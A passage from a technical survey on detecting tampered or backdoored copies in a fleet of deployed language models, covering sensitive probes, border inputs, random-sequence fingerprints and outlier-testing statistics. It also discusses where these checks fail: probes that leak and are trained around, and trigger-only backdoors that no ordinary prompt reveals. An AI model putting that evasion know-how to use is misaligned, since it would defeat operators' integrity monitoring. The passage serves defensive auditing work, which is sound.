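| Token-DiFR | Reference weights, a known sampling procedure, and a shared seed or temperature 0 | Harmless variation rarely changes the chosen token by a large margin | Probably, with enough tokens and a matching setup | Probably, if the prompts show the traces | Only if a prompt contains the trigger |

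## Probes that react to small changes in a model

A statistical test can use only the differences that its prompts reveal, and most prompts reveal very little. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 99.9% of the time, and a light fine-tune lowers this to 99.8%. An auditor would need about 30,000 answers per copy to tell the two apart at the false-alarm rate needed for the fleet, because nearly all the answers are the same word.

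Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, altered three handwritten-digit classifiers in four ways, including quantization and fine-tuning, and used ordinary test images as probes. The altered networks classified fewer than 2% of the images differently from the originals. If an altered model's answer to each probe changes with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of s answers changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. For a 99% chance of seeing a change, an auditor needs 459 probes if p is 1% but only seven if p is 50%.

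### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a probe is how far the output distribution moves when the weights move slightly. Let θ be the original weights and Δ a small change to them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers of the two copies to input x, which measures the average evidence per answer, is approximately

½ ΔᵀF(x)Δ

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to each weight and each pair of weights. The formula has no first-order term, so halving the size of an alteration cuts the evidence per answer to a quarter and quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it.

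The auditor does not know Δ in advance, so they look for an input x for which F(x) is large in most directions. A common summary of F(x) is its trace, the sum of the responses to changing each weight on its own.

### The first sensitive probes

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes such probes for image classifiers in the cloud. It defines sensitivity as the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every weight considered. The researchers considered only the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. Their program starts from an ordinary image, repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise this sum, and stops before the image looks unusual.

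A single image cannot test all the weights. If a unit in the network outputs zero for an image, the weights on its outgoing connections don't affect the answer, so that image can't reveal changes to them. He and colleagues therefore chose a set of images that together activate as many units as possible. With fewer than ten images, they detected over 99% of alterations, even when the service returned only the most likely label.

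Le Merrer and Trédan looked for inputs near a decision boundary, where two classes tie for first place. A small change in the weights shifts the boundary, and nearby inputs end up on the other side. They tried three ways of finding such inputs:

- They nudged test images until the class just changed.
- They added small random errors to the reference's weights and kept the test images whose class changed.
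- They generated images of random black and white pixels, which lie far from the training data, where training does little to fix the boundaries.

Nudged images worked best on average, and in the best case 86% of them changed class after an alteration. The random images can be made without knowing the weights, and about 45% of them changed class on a classifier with a backdoor, compared with 5% of ordinary test images. If the probes react independently, ten random images would expose this classifier 99.8% of the time and ten ordinary images 42% of the time, without any image having to contain the trigger.

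A classifier of this kind always gives the same label to the same image, so a single changed label proves that something is different. A single changed answer from a language model does not prove this, because an unaltered copy may answer the same prompt in several ways.

### Optimised prompts for language models

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted sensitive probes to language models. Calculating the sensitivity to billions of weights takes a lot of compute, and optimising it requires second derivatives. ESF instead uses a quantity that rises and falls with sensitivity but takes less compute to calculate. The model's last layer multiplies a vector r, its internal summary of the text so far, by a weight matrix W to produce the token scores. If an alteration changes W by ΔW, the scores change by ΔW·r, so the same alteration has a larger effect when r is longer. ESF therefore searches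 for prompts that make r as long as possible. This cut the time to generate a probe by about 71% and the memory by 37%.

The argument that a prompt sensitive to one layer is also sensitive to the others relies on several assumptions about the network. Bai and colleagues tested it on only one small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and found that the layers' sensitivities rose together.

ESF records the 50 most likely first tokens for each probe, to allow for random sampling, and flags any copy whose response starts with a different token. Bai and colleagues also choose probes whose internal vectors are far apart, so that the probes react to different alterations. In one experiment with two probes per check, this raised detection from 62% to 88%.

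Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, state the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the weights are θ, and the alternative is that they are θ + Δ for some unknown nonzero Δ. If Δ were known, the best probe would be the one with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since it is unknown, they look for probes with a large trace of F(x), and show that a simpler quantity, S(x), sets a lower limit on the trace. S(x) is the length of the gradient of the output's entropy, which measures how quickly the randomness of the next token changes as the weights change.

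A probe with high entropy would also vary a great deal on an unaltered copy. RESF therefore maximises

S(x) − λH(x)

where H(x) is the entropy and λ sets how much weight stability receives. The ideal probe has one dominant next token whose probability falls steeply when the weights change. Both parts of the formula matter. For copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a backdoor from full fine-tuning, a single probe detected 89% with the complete formula, 64% with S(x) alone and 43% with low entropy alone. With prompts that nobody had optimised, the same test detected 24%.

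The test sends each probe up to 100 times and flags a copy in either of two ways:

1. A token outside the recorded list appears too early. If such tokens have a total probability of 0.1% and the auditor accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, one of them among roughly the first ten answers is enough.
2. The frequencies of the recorded tokens do not match the original distribution at any plausible temperature. A new temperature turns each probability pᵢ into pᵢ^β / Σpⱼ^β for a single number β, so the test fits β to the answers and then checks the remaining mismatch.

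The table shows detection rates across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

| Alteration | ESF, one probe | ESF, five probes | RESF, one probe | RESF, five probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning | 76–100% | 100% | 76–89% | over 99.9% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 63–87% | 99.8–100% | 35–55% | 96–100% |
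| Harmless data, LoRA | 56–80% | 99.8–100% | 32–64% | 98–100% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43–66% | 99–100% | 38–82% | 97–100% |

RESF also detected a backdoor very early in training. After ten steps on poisoned data, one probe caught 37.65% of the altered copies and five caught 98.80%. Five independent probes that each caught 37.65% would together catch about 91%, so the probes must have complemented each other to reach 98.80%.

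The false-alarm rates are harder to interpret. ESF had no false alarms when the service drew only from its 50 most likely tokens, but when it drew from 100, the rate was 11.2% with one probe and 2.8% with five. A test that flags a copy if any probe fails should produce more false alarms with five probes than with one. RESF's rates also fell, from 1.52% to 0.54% on the smallest model. An auditor should measure these rates on the fleet's own unaltered copies before relying on either method.

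Hu and colleagues also try to prove that low entropy keeps false alarms rare, but their proof contains an error. They claim that the chance of getting any token other than the most likely one is at most the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If two tokens each have a 50% chance and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, that limit is 6%, but the true chance is 50%. A looser limit, the entropy itself, is valid.

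Testing the fleet of 1,000 copies would take 5,000 one-token answers with five ESF probes, or up to 500,000 with five RESF probes. Designing the probes takes longer. Hu and colleagues needed about eight hours on two GPUs to make 100 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Both methods require the reference's weights, and the auditor has to keep the probes secret. When Bai and colleagues trained an altered copy to give the expected answers to leaked probes, single leaked probes soon stopped detecting it, though unleaked ones still worked fairly well. The prompts also tend to look like gibberish, which a host could learn to recognise.

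### Why ties make good probes

Chauvin and colleagues designed probes that require no access to the weights. The probes use border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token. The analysis covers only the first token of each answer.

Suppose an alteration moves the weights a small distance ε in direction h. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each token's probability with respect to each weight. The probabilities then change by about εJh, and the auditor wants to detect this change.

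The noise comes from random sampling. If the auditor estimates the probabilities p from n answers, the errors have covariance V/n, where V = diag(p) − ppᵀ. For a token with probability pᵢ, this gives the familiar variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The inverse of V is the Fisher information of the output distribution. (The probabilities add up to 1, so the calculation leaves out one token to make V invertible.) The squared signal-to-noise ratio is

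SNR²(h) = hᵀJᵀV⁻¹Jh

The matrix JᵀV⁻¹J is the same F(x) as before, now written with the signal and noise separated. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the power of the best possible test approaches Φ(ε√n · SNR − 1.645), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. For the earlier probe with "yes" rates of 50% and 60%, 100 answers give ε√n · SNR = 0.10/0.05 = 2 and a power of about 64%, close to the exact calculation of 62%.

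The next step brings in the temperature, τ. The model turns scores into probabilities by dividing each score by τ, taking the exponential and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A small change in the scores therefore changes the probabilities by V/τ times that change. Let u be the list of rates at which the tokens' scores change as the weights move in direction h. Then Jh = Vu/τ, and substituting this into the formula gives

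SNR²(h) = uᵀVu / τ²

The numerator is the variance of the score changes when tokens are drawn from the output distribution. Lowering the temperature makes τ² smaller, which raises the ratio, but it also concentrates the probability on the top token or tokens, which can remove that variance.

Chauvin and colleagues proved which effect wins as the temperature approaches zero:

- If one token has the highest score, SNR goes to zero. The probability of every other token shrinks exponentially, much faster than τ² does.
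- If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, SNR goes to infinity. The tied tokens keep equal shares of the probability, so the variance does not vanish. The only exceptions are alterations that change the scores of all the tied tokens by exactly the same amount.

With two tokens, the formula becomes SNR² = p(1 − p)(u₁ − u₂)²/τ², where p is the probability of the first token. The table shows how often a copy returns the first token before and after an alteration that lowers that token's score by 0.02 relative to the second. It covers two prompts, one where the tokens were tied before the alteration and one where the first token led by 0.5.

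| Temperature | Tied scores | First token ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 49.5% | 62.2% → 61.8% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 45.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 11.9% | 100% → 100% |

Detecting this alteration from the tied prompt with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 takes about 230,000 answers at temperature 1, but about 35 at temperature 0.01. On the other prompt, the lower temperature makes the alteration undetectable.

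The theorem may also explain a weakness of RESF. Its probes, which have one dominant token, work at ordinary temperatures but should fail as the temperature falls. Hu and colleagues found that detection with five probes dropped to about 85% in the worst case at temperature 0.1.

Chauvin and colleagues observed many exact ties between scores, although ties should almost never occur if scores can take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small numerical differences between runs. At temperature 0, these differences determine which of two nearly tied tokens a model returns.

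### Finding and using border inputs

The method of Chauvin and colleagues, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), has four steps:

1. The auditor prepares a long list of very short prompts, usually a single token each.
2. The auditor sends each prompt three times at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token.
3. For each border input kept, the auditor collects 50 answers as a record.
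4. At each later check, the auditor sends the border inputs a few more times and compares the answers with the record.

Three tries per prompt is a compromise. If two tokens are equally likely, two tries reveal the tie half the time and three reveal it three-quarters of the time. A fourth try would be worthwhile only if more than 75% of the prompts were border inputs.

The simplest way to compare answers is to report a change if any token appears in only the recorded answers or only the new ones. Chauvin and colleagues show that this rule is close to optimal for two tied tokens when an alteration leaves only one of them. However, it needs enough new answers to avoid false alarms. If an unaltered model is equally likely to give either token, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, and the rule would wrongly report a change. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues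 instead averaged the total variation distance between old and new answers over five prompts.

B3IT was tested on nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which were altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights and adding random noise. Between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts were border inputs, depending on the model. Each check used five prompts with three answers each. The AUC averaged 0.9 across all models and alterations, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

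B3IT detected even the smallest fine-tune tested, a single training step on a single example, with an AUC of 0.87. This is the most encouraging result for case A, but each check used only 15 one-token answers, which is too few for a fleet. At an AUC of 0.9, about 100 of the 999 unaltered copies would, on average, score higher than the altered one.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They found 206 border inputs on one endpoint in 3,000 requests, but none on some others in 6,000. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token it generated.

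In an earlier trial, B3IT found border inputs on 53 of 93 endpoints and checked those 53 once a day for 23 days. A change counted only if the answers stayed close to the record for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. In one case, a public changelog confirms that the provider Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model on 29 January 2026. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. For the rest, nothing shows whether the model, the software or the hardware changed. The trial also cannot show how many smaller changes B3IT missed.

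### From one endpoint to a fleet

B3IT compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones, whereas an auditor of a fleet wants to compare copies with each other. That comparison works only if unaltered copies have the same border inputs.

Chauvin and colleagues tested whether border inputs carry over between providers of the same model, using 28 models on 86 endpoints. The odds that a prompt was a border input at one provider were 2.40 times as high if it was a border input at another. Between different models, the ratio was 1.07, which indicates almost no relationship. The same-model effect is still modest. If 2% of the prompts that weren't border inputs at the first provider were border inputs at the second, only about 4.7% of the first provider's border inputs would be. Some of the mismatch may come from the search, since three tries miss at least a quarter of border inputs.

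Copies in one fleet should agree more often than this, because providers differ in quantization, software and hardware. Chauvin and colleagues did not measure agreement within a fleet. Border inputs also react to harmless differences, so a copy on another type of GPU might keep returning the same token while the rest alternate between two.

An operator could deal with this by searching for border inputs on several trusted copies of each accepted configuration and keeping those that work on all of them. Alternatively, the operator could record each copy's own border inputs and compare the copy with its own past behavior, as B3IT does. Separate records tolerate differences between machines, but the operator would miss a copy that was altered before its record was made.

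Collecting more answers per copy would solve the false-alarm problem if the probes were good enough. Suppose each of five border inputs has two equally likely tokens on every unaltered copy, but the altered copy always gives the same one. With three answers per prompt, an unaltered copy gives matching answers on all five prompts with probability (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so the auditor would expect about one false alarm in the fleet. With five answers per prompt, the probability is (1/16)⁵, less than one in a million. This requires 25 one-token answers per copy, or 25,000 for the fleet. An auditor would need more answers in practice, because the tokens on real border inputs are less evenly likely and some inputs would not react to the alteration.

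With batch-invariant kernels, answers at temperature 0 would never vary, so the search in step 2 would find nothing. But an operator with the weights can read the token scores directly and pick prompts where the top scores are nearly tied. If all the copies also ran the same software on the same type of GPU, one answer per probe would be enough.

### Random sequences

A border input yields one useful token per answer, while a longer answer can combine many small differences. FLIPS, the method of Richardeau and colleagues, uses longer answers, recognising a configuration by its attempts at random sequences of two tokens. The tokens can be ordinary words, such as "car" and "sun", and FLIPS converts each sequence into a string of at least 100 zeros and ones. The statistics it calculates from the string include 31 from a standard set of tests for random-number generators.

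If the model were good at this task, the two words would be equally likely at every step, and the sequence would reveal little about the model. Richardeau and colleagues found that, for most pairs of words, the two words' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other in fewer than a quarter of the steps. In the remaining steps, the model clearly favoured one word. Which word it favours depends on the weights, the system prompt and the temperature.

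FLIPS identified known configurations with 60% accuracy from eight answers, 77% from 32, and 83% from 64. It rarely confused different base models, but system prompts and quantization levels were harder to tell apart. At temperature 1 with no system prompt, it recognised 87% of samples from 4-bit versions and 61% from 8-bit versions. It recognised 75% of samples from models whose weights had been edited to remove refusal behaviour.

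FLIPS performs much worse on new configurations, and an altered copy would be one. It matched 91% of new configurations to a known one that differed in only one attribute. The AUC for detecting that a configuration was new was about 0.69, rising to 0.85 for those that differed from every known configuration in at least two attributes. An altered copy usually differs from the others in only one respect, which is the harder case. An auditor would probably do better to compare the copies' statistics directly than to identify each copy with a classifier.

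### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The probes described so far are fixed before the audit begins. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) presents an adaptive method, which chooses the next query based on earlier results. The method is meant to identify which model a service runs when its system prompt and sampling settings are unknown.

First, another language model writes questions suited to the service's subject, such as medicine or programming. The questions should lead to a fairly stable line of reasoning but leave room for differences in wording. A request for a poem would produce too much variation, and a simple factual question would get the same answer from every model. AdaptPrint then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

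- Direct probing gives the candidates the same question and compares their answers with the service's answer.
- Continuation probing uses the service's own answer as a starting point for the candidates to continue.
- Follow-up probing asks a further question that takes the earlier answer into account.

The method picks the candidate whose answers are most similar overall. A small experiment by Li and colleagues supports starting from the service's own text. They collected 50 answers from each of four models and had every model score all of them. Each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers, even though the temperatures varied.

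With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint identified the correct model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points above the best earlier method. The correct model was in its top five 92.1% of the time.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well AdaptPrint would find an altered copy. It is designed to recognise a model despite changes in its configuration, much like an ownership fingerprint, so a lightly fine-tuned copy might well still match the original. The adaptive part may be more useful to a fleet auditor. If a copy gives an unusual answer, the auditor can send the same text to the reference and to other copies, ask all of them to continue it, and see whether the difference grows or disappears.

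### Finding an alteration without knowing the trigger

An auditor can detect cases A and B without knowing any trigger because the model also uses the altered weights to answer ordinary prompts. In case A, the output should change for most border inputs if the shift in scores is large compared with the usual numerical noise.

In case B, the attacker trains the copy on examples that contain the trigger, but the training changes weights that the model uses for all its text. Bai and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 5,000 examples, 500 of which contained a trigger. They made their probes from the original models alone, and five probes detected at least 99.6% of the backdoored copies.

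However, the probes detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor itself. In the same experiments, they detected copies trained only on harmless examples at similar rates. A flagged copy may therefore contain no backdoor. An attacker who made a smaller or more careful change might also leave weaker traces.

In case C, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is exactly zero on every input without the trigger, and optimising the prompt cannot increase it. Case C is also the exception to the low-temperature theorem, because the scores of tied tokens do not move relative to each other. Chauvin and colleagues show that a random change to the weights almost never falls into that exception, but an attacker can choose the change deliberately.

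In 2018, He and colleagues acknowledged that a customer who does not know the trigger of an ideal backdoor cannot construct an input that reveals it. Their probes caught real backdoors because the attacks of the time also changed the model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

Le Merrer and Trédan illustrate the difference between a weak probe and an alteration that no available probe can reveal. They set the smallest weights of a digit classifier to zero, raising the cutoff step by step. At a cutoff of 0.004, accuracy on 10,000 test images changed by about 0.02 percentage points, but none of their 100 probes reacted. Better probes could have caught it. At 0.003, the weights had changed but the accuracy had not, and they treated the original and altered classifiers as indistinguishable on the whole test set. An image outside the set might still have separated them. In case C, only an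 input that contains the trigger can separate the altered model from the original.

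## Spreading queries across copies to find the odd one

An auditor with a good probe but no trusted reference can compare the copies with each other and look for the one that differs most from the rest. The auditor still has to decide how many queries to send to each copy, and whether to fix those numbers in advance or adjust them as responses come in.

### Comparing the copies with each other

Statisticians call this problem outlier hypothesis testing. *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (Li, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) sets out the basic version, which has N sequences of n observations each. For a fleet, a sequence is one copy's n answers to the same probe. One sequence, the outlier, follows a distribution Q, and all the others follow P. The auditor knows only that the two distributions differ, not what either one is, and has to identify the outlier.

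The generalised-likelihood test treats each copy in turn as the suspect. It estimates Q from the suspect's answers and P from the average of all the other copies' answers, and works out how probable the observed answers would be if those estimates were right. It names the suspect that gives the highest probability. Li and colleagues show that this is the same as choosing the copy i with the smallest value of

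Σ D(γⱼ ‖ γ̄), summed over all copies j except i

Here γⱼ is the list of answer frequencies from copy j, γ̄ is the average of these lists with copy i left out, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The test leaves out one copy at a time and identifies the one whose removal makes the rest most alike.

Suppose five copies each answer a yes-or-no probe ten times and say "yes" 5, 4, 6, 5 and 10 times. The test leaves out one copy at a time and adds up the KL divergences of the other four from their average answer distribution. The sum is 0.04 when the fifth copy is left out and between 0.53 and 0.63 when any other copy is, so the test identifies the fifth as the odd one.

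### What holds when neither distribution is known

If the auditor knew both P and Q, the probability of naming the wrong copy would shrink roughly as e^(−2nB), where B = −ln Σ √(P(y)Q(y)) is the Bhattacharyya distance. The exponent includes a factor of 2 because a mistake requires the altered copy to look ordinary and an unaltered one to look odd. For the earlier probe, with "yes" rates of 50% and 60%, 2B is about 0.010. In a fleet of 1,000, about 1,130 answers per copy are enough to bring the probability of a mistake below 1%.

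Li and colleagues proved that the error probability of the generalised-likelihood test also shrinks exponentially when neither distribution is known, provided that P and Q differ, every answer is possible under both, and N is at least three. With few copies the rate can be lower than 2B, but it approaches 2B as N grows, because a single altered copy has less influence on the average. Lacking a reference should therefore lower the rate only slightly in a fleet of 1,000. However, the theorem takes the number of answers to infinity before the number of copies, so it doesn't guarantee this for 20 answers each.

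The result changes if the fleet may contain no altered copy. Li and colleagues proved that no test can then make every kind of error shrink exponentially for all possible Q, even if the auditor knows P, because Q may be arbitrarily close to P. They modified the test to name a copy only if the evidence exceeds a threshold that falls slowly as answers accumulate. The probability of missing the altered copy or naming the wrong one still shrinks exponentially, but the probability of a false alarm in a fleet with no altered copy merely tends to zero.

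A universal guarantee is also impossible when an unknown number of copies are altered, each differently. The threshold test in *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (Zhou, Wei and Hero, 2020) makes false alarms and misidentified copies exponentially rare, but it may report that no copies are altered when the alterations are too small for the threshold. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand how small an alteration is worth finding.

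Computation is also a problem, because the test checks every possible set of altered copies. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten copies from 1,000. The method in *Exponentially Consistent Low-Complexity Outlier Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Sequences* (Zhu and Zhou, 2026) avoids this search when the number of altered copies is known. It picks a copy at random, ranks all copies by their distance from it, and uses the middle-ranked copy as the standard. That copy should be unaltered whether or not the first one was, because more than half the fleet lies close to an unaltered copy and far from an altered one.

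### Asking one copy at a time

The auditor can also query one copy at a time and use the answers so far to choose which copy to query next, rather than sending every copy the same number of queries as before. This is called odd-arm identification, after the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines. *Learning to detect an oddball target* (Vaidhiyan and Sundaresan, 2015) studied the problem to model how people spot an odd image among identical ones. Its analysis covers counts of random events, such as the firing of a neuron. *Learning to detect an oddball target with observations from an exponential family* (Prabhu, Bhashyam and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to a wide class of distributions, including those for answers with two possible values.

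Let α be the accepted probability of naming the wrong copy. Any method that meets this limit for all P and Q needs, on average, at least about ln(1/α)/D* queries. If copy i is the altered one and λ is the list of shares of the queries that go to each copy, then

D* = max over λ, min over j, P′ and Q′, of [λᵢ D(Q‖P′) + λⱼ D(P‖Q′) + (1 − λᵢ − λⱼ) D(P‖P′)]

The minimum is over all false explanations of the answers, in which some other copy j is altered and follows Q′, while copy i and the rest follow P′. The bracket is the average evidence per query against such an explanation. The false explanation that is hardest to rule out sets Q′ equal to P, so queries to copy j give no evidence against it, and places P′ between P and Q. The maximum is over the share of queries the auditor gives each copy, chosen to rule out even this explanation as quickly as possible.

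Suppose that on a border input, unaltered copies return two tokens equally often and the altered copy almost always returns the first. In a large fleet, the best share of queries for the altered copy is then about 60%. The best compromise P′ gives the first token 80% of the time, and D*, the average evidence per query, is about ln(5/4) ≈ 0.223.

Vaidhiyan and Sundaresan also give a policy that approaches the bound:

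1. For each copy, the auditor calculates how well the answers fit the explanation that this copy is the altered one, averaged over possible values of P and Q. The auditor divides this by the fit of the best rival explanation, with P and Q chosen to favour the rival, and takes the logarithm.
2. The copy with the highest score becomes the suspect.
3. If its score is at least ln((N − 1)/α), the auditor stops and names it.
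4. Otherwise, the auditor picks the next copy at random, using the shares λ that would be best if the suspect were the altered copy and the current estimates of P and Q were correct.

Averaging in step 1 keeps the score from overstating the evidence, and the policy meets the limit α for any number of copies. For 1,000 copies and α = 1%, the threshold is 11.5. If one copy always gives the same answer, each of its answers adds at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to its score once the auditor knows that the other copies are evenly split. The auditor therefore needs at least 17 identical answers to convict it.

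Prabhu and colleagues added a penalty for switching between copies, and showed that it becomes negligible as α approaches zero if the policy tends to stay with the same copy for a while. An auditor who has to open a new connection for each copy incurs such a penalty, though probably a small one.

### The cost of looking at every copy

With α = 1%, the bound for this border input is about 20 queries in total, which no auditor could achieve with 1,000 copies. Twenty queries reach at most 20 copies, so the auditor would have at most a 2% chance of querying the altered one.

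The bound is still correct, but it describes the case where the number of copies is fixed and α approaches zero. It compares the truth with one false explanation at a time, so it includes the queries needed to confirm a suspect but leaves out most of those needed to find one. As α shrinks, confirmation takes more queries, and eventually more than the search does. In this example, the bound would reach 1,000 queries only at an α of about 10⁻⁹⁷.

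Research on related bandit problems has found similar gaps. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2017) proved in *The Simulator* that the number of samples needed at moderate error levels can be substantially higher than the limiting formula suggests. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) shows that at the common error level of 5%, terms that do not depend on the error level can dominate the total. *On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (2022) proves that additional samples are needed in proportion to the number of arms.

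*The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (Malloy, Tang and Nowak, 2012) gives a more useful bound for the fleet. It considers an endless supply of items, each atypical with a small probability, and a searcher who has to find one atypical item. If one copy in 1,000 is altered and the searcher accepts a 1% chance of error, then by the paper's theorem the searcher needs about 970 queries to find an altered copy with the border input and about 15 more to confirm it. For the probe with "yes" rates of 50% and 60%, the search takes at least about 47,500 queries and the confirmation about 500. In both cases, nearly all the queries go to unaltered copies, so the searcher saves queries mainly by clearing those copies quickly.

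### Searching the fleet with one border input

Suppose Chauvin and colleagues' search finds a border input on which every unaltered copy returns either of two tokens with equal probability, independently each time, while the altered copy always returns the same one of the two. The auditor does not know which one.

With a fixed design, the auditor queries every copy 20 times (20,000 queries in total) and flags any copy that gave the same token every time. An unaltered copy does this with probability 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 524,000. Across 999 unaltered copies, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 0.2%.

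An adaptive auditor stops querying a copy once it has returned both tokens, since the altered copy never does. The first answer can be either token, and the other takes two more queries on average, so an unaltered copy needs about three queries. Testing the whole fleet takes 999 × 3 + 20 ≈ 3,017 queries, with a standard deviation of about 45. The auditor flags the same copies as before, because a copy not ruled out after 20 answers has given the same token 20 times.

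| Answers per remaining copy | Total queries so far | Unaltered copies remaining, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 5 | 2,877 | 62 |
| 10 | 3,003 | 2 |
| 20 | 3,017 | 0.002 |

An auditor who is certain that exactly one copy is altered can test the copies one at a time and stop at the first that gives 20 identical answers. On average, this happens halfway through the fleet, after about 1,500 queries. Without that certainty, the auditor has to check every copy.

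The advantage of adaptive search grows with the size of the fleet. Malloy and Nowak (2012), in *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery*, show that a fixed design needs at least about ln N/D(Q‖P) answers per copy to find every altered copy and flag no others. For this border input, that is 10 answers per copy for a fleet of 1,000 and 20 for a million. The lower limit for adaptive methods depends on the number of altered copies, not the size of the fleet. With a million copies, the auditor would still need only about three queries per unaltered copy.

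The paper's method, sequential thresholding, works much like this search. In each pass it measures all the remaining items and discards about half of the ordinary ones. It requires knowing P but not the exact form of Q, so it suits an auditor who knows the fleet's normal behaviour but not what the attacker did.

Dropping copies from the search saves far fewer queries when ordinary answers can't show that a copy is unaltered. In the earlier example, unaltered copies never give a certain answer and the altered copy gives it 1% of the time, so any other answer is almost no evidence of whether a copy is altered. Querying the copies in turn until the telltale answer appears takes about 100,000 queries on average, close to the minimum set by Malloy, Tang and Nowak's theorem. The border input is the opposite case, because one answer can rule a copy out for good but no answer can prove that it is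 altered.

The rule also assumes that the altered copy always gives the same answer. In the earlier example of a tied prompt at temperature 0.01, a small alteration changed the split from 50/50 to about 12/88. That copy would give 20 identical answers only 8% of the time, so the auditor would usually clear it by mistake. A safer method is to keep a running likelihood ratio for each copy, multiply it by Q(y)/P(y) after each answer, and drop the copy only when the ratio falls below 0.05. This misses the altered copy at most 5% of the time, before any later confirmation. If the auditor knows which token the alteration favours, this method takes eight or nine queries per unaltered copy, or about 8,500 for the fleet.

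### Uneven ties and correlated answers

Real border inputs are rarely split exactly 50/50. If unaltered copies return the two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, seeing both takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 queries on average. The number of false suspects grows much faster than this cost:

| Split on unaltered copies | Queries per unaltered copy, stopping at 20 | Unaltered copies that look constant after 20 |
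|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.0 | 0.002 |
| 70/30 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 80/20 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 90/10 | 8.9 | 121 |

The auditor can keep querying only the copies that have given the same answer every time. With a 90/10 split, it takes about 110 identical answers per copy to reduce the expected number of false suspects to 0.01. Because most copies drop out early, the whole search takes roughly 10,000 queries, compared with 110,000 if every copy received all 110. But if the altered copy always returns the token that the others return 90% of the time, it is hard to distinguish from them, and an input with a more even split would work better.

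Correlation between answers is harder to deal with. Because server load can decide between tied tokens at temperature 0, an unaltered copy may return the same token 20 times in a minute if the load stays steady. If each answer repeats the previous one with probability r, an unaltered copy gives 20 identical answers with probability r¹⁹. About 14 unaltered copies would then look constant if r is 0.8, and about 135 if r is 0.9, compared with the 0.002 calculated for independent answers.

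Karthik and Sundaresan (2019), in *Learning to Detect an Odd Markov Arm*, analyse a version of the problem in which each observation depends on the previous one from the same arm. They again obtain a bound proportional to ln(1/α), and a policy that comes arbitrarily close to it. At random moments, the policy picks from all the arms with equal probability, regardless of which one is the current suspect, so that every arm continues to be sampled. Their model assumes that an arm changes state only when it is observed. Server load keeps changing between queries, so the fleet is closer to the "restless" version in *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (2021).

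Asking each copy one question, moving on to the others and returning some minutes later should give more independent answers than asking a copy 20 questions in a row. Using several border inputs also helps, because a batch size that favours one token on the first input need not do so on the others. The auditor should measure how often unaltered copies repeat themselves before relying on any probability that assumes independent answers.

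Noise that many copies share causes a different error. If traffic peaks in the evening and pushes every copy towards the same token, copies tested in the evening will look odd compared with those tested in the morning. Sending each round of queries to the whole fleet at about the same time avoids this.

### Screening in two stages

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for one copy, but in this fleet it flags about 50 unaltered ones. Even if it also flags the altered copy, each flagged copy has only about a 2% chance of being the altered one. This is the multiple-testing problem. Malloy and Nowak control the family-wise error rate, which they define as the probability that the set of flagged items differs in any way from the true set.

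Applying a strict test to every copy would solve the problem at a high price. A cheaper way is to screen all the copies with a lenient test and apply a strict one only to those that it flags. For the probe with "yes" rates of 50% and 60%, approximate costs are:

| Design | Answers per copy | Copies tested | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict test | 766 | 1,000 | 766,000 |
| Two stages: lenient screen | 265 | 1,000 | 265,000 |
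| Two stages: strict second test | 664 | about 51 | 34,000 |

Both designs find the altered copy about 90% of the time and produce about 0.01 false alarms per audit, but the two-stage design uses 299,000 answers, about 60% fewer than the other design. The screen and the second test each have 95% power, and a copy has to fail both to be flagged, so the combined power is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

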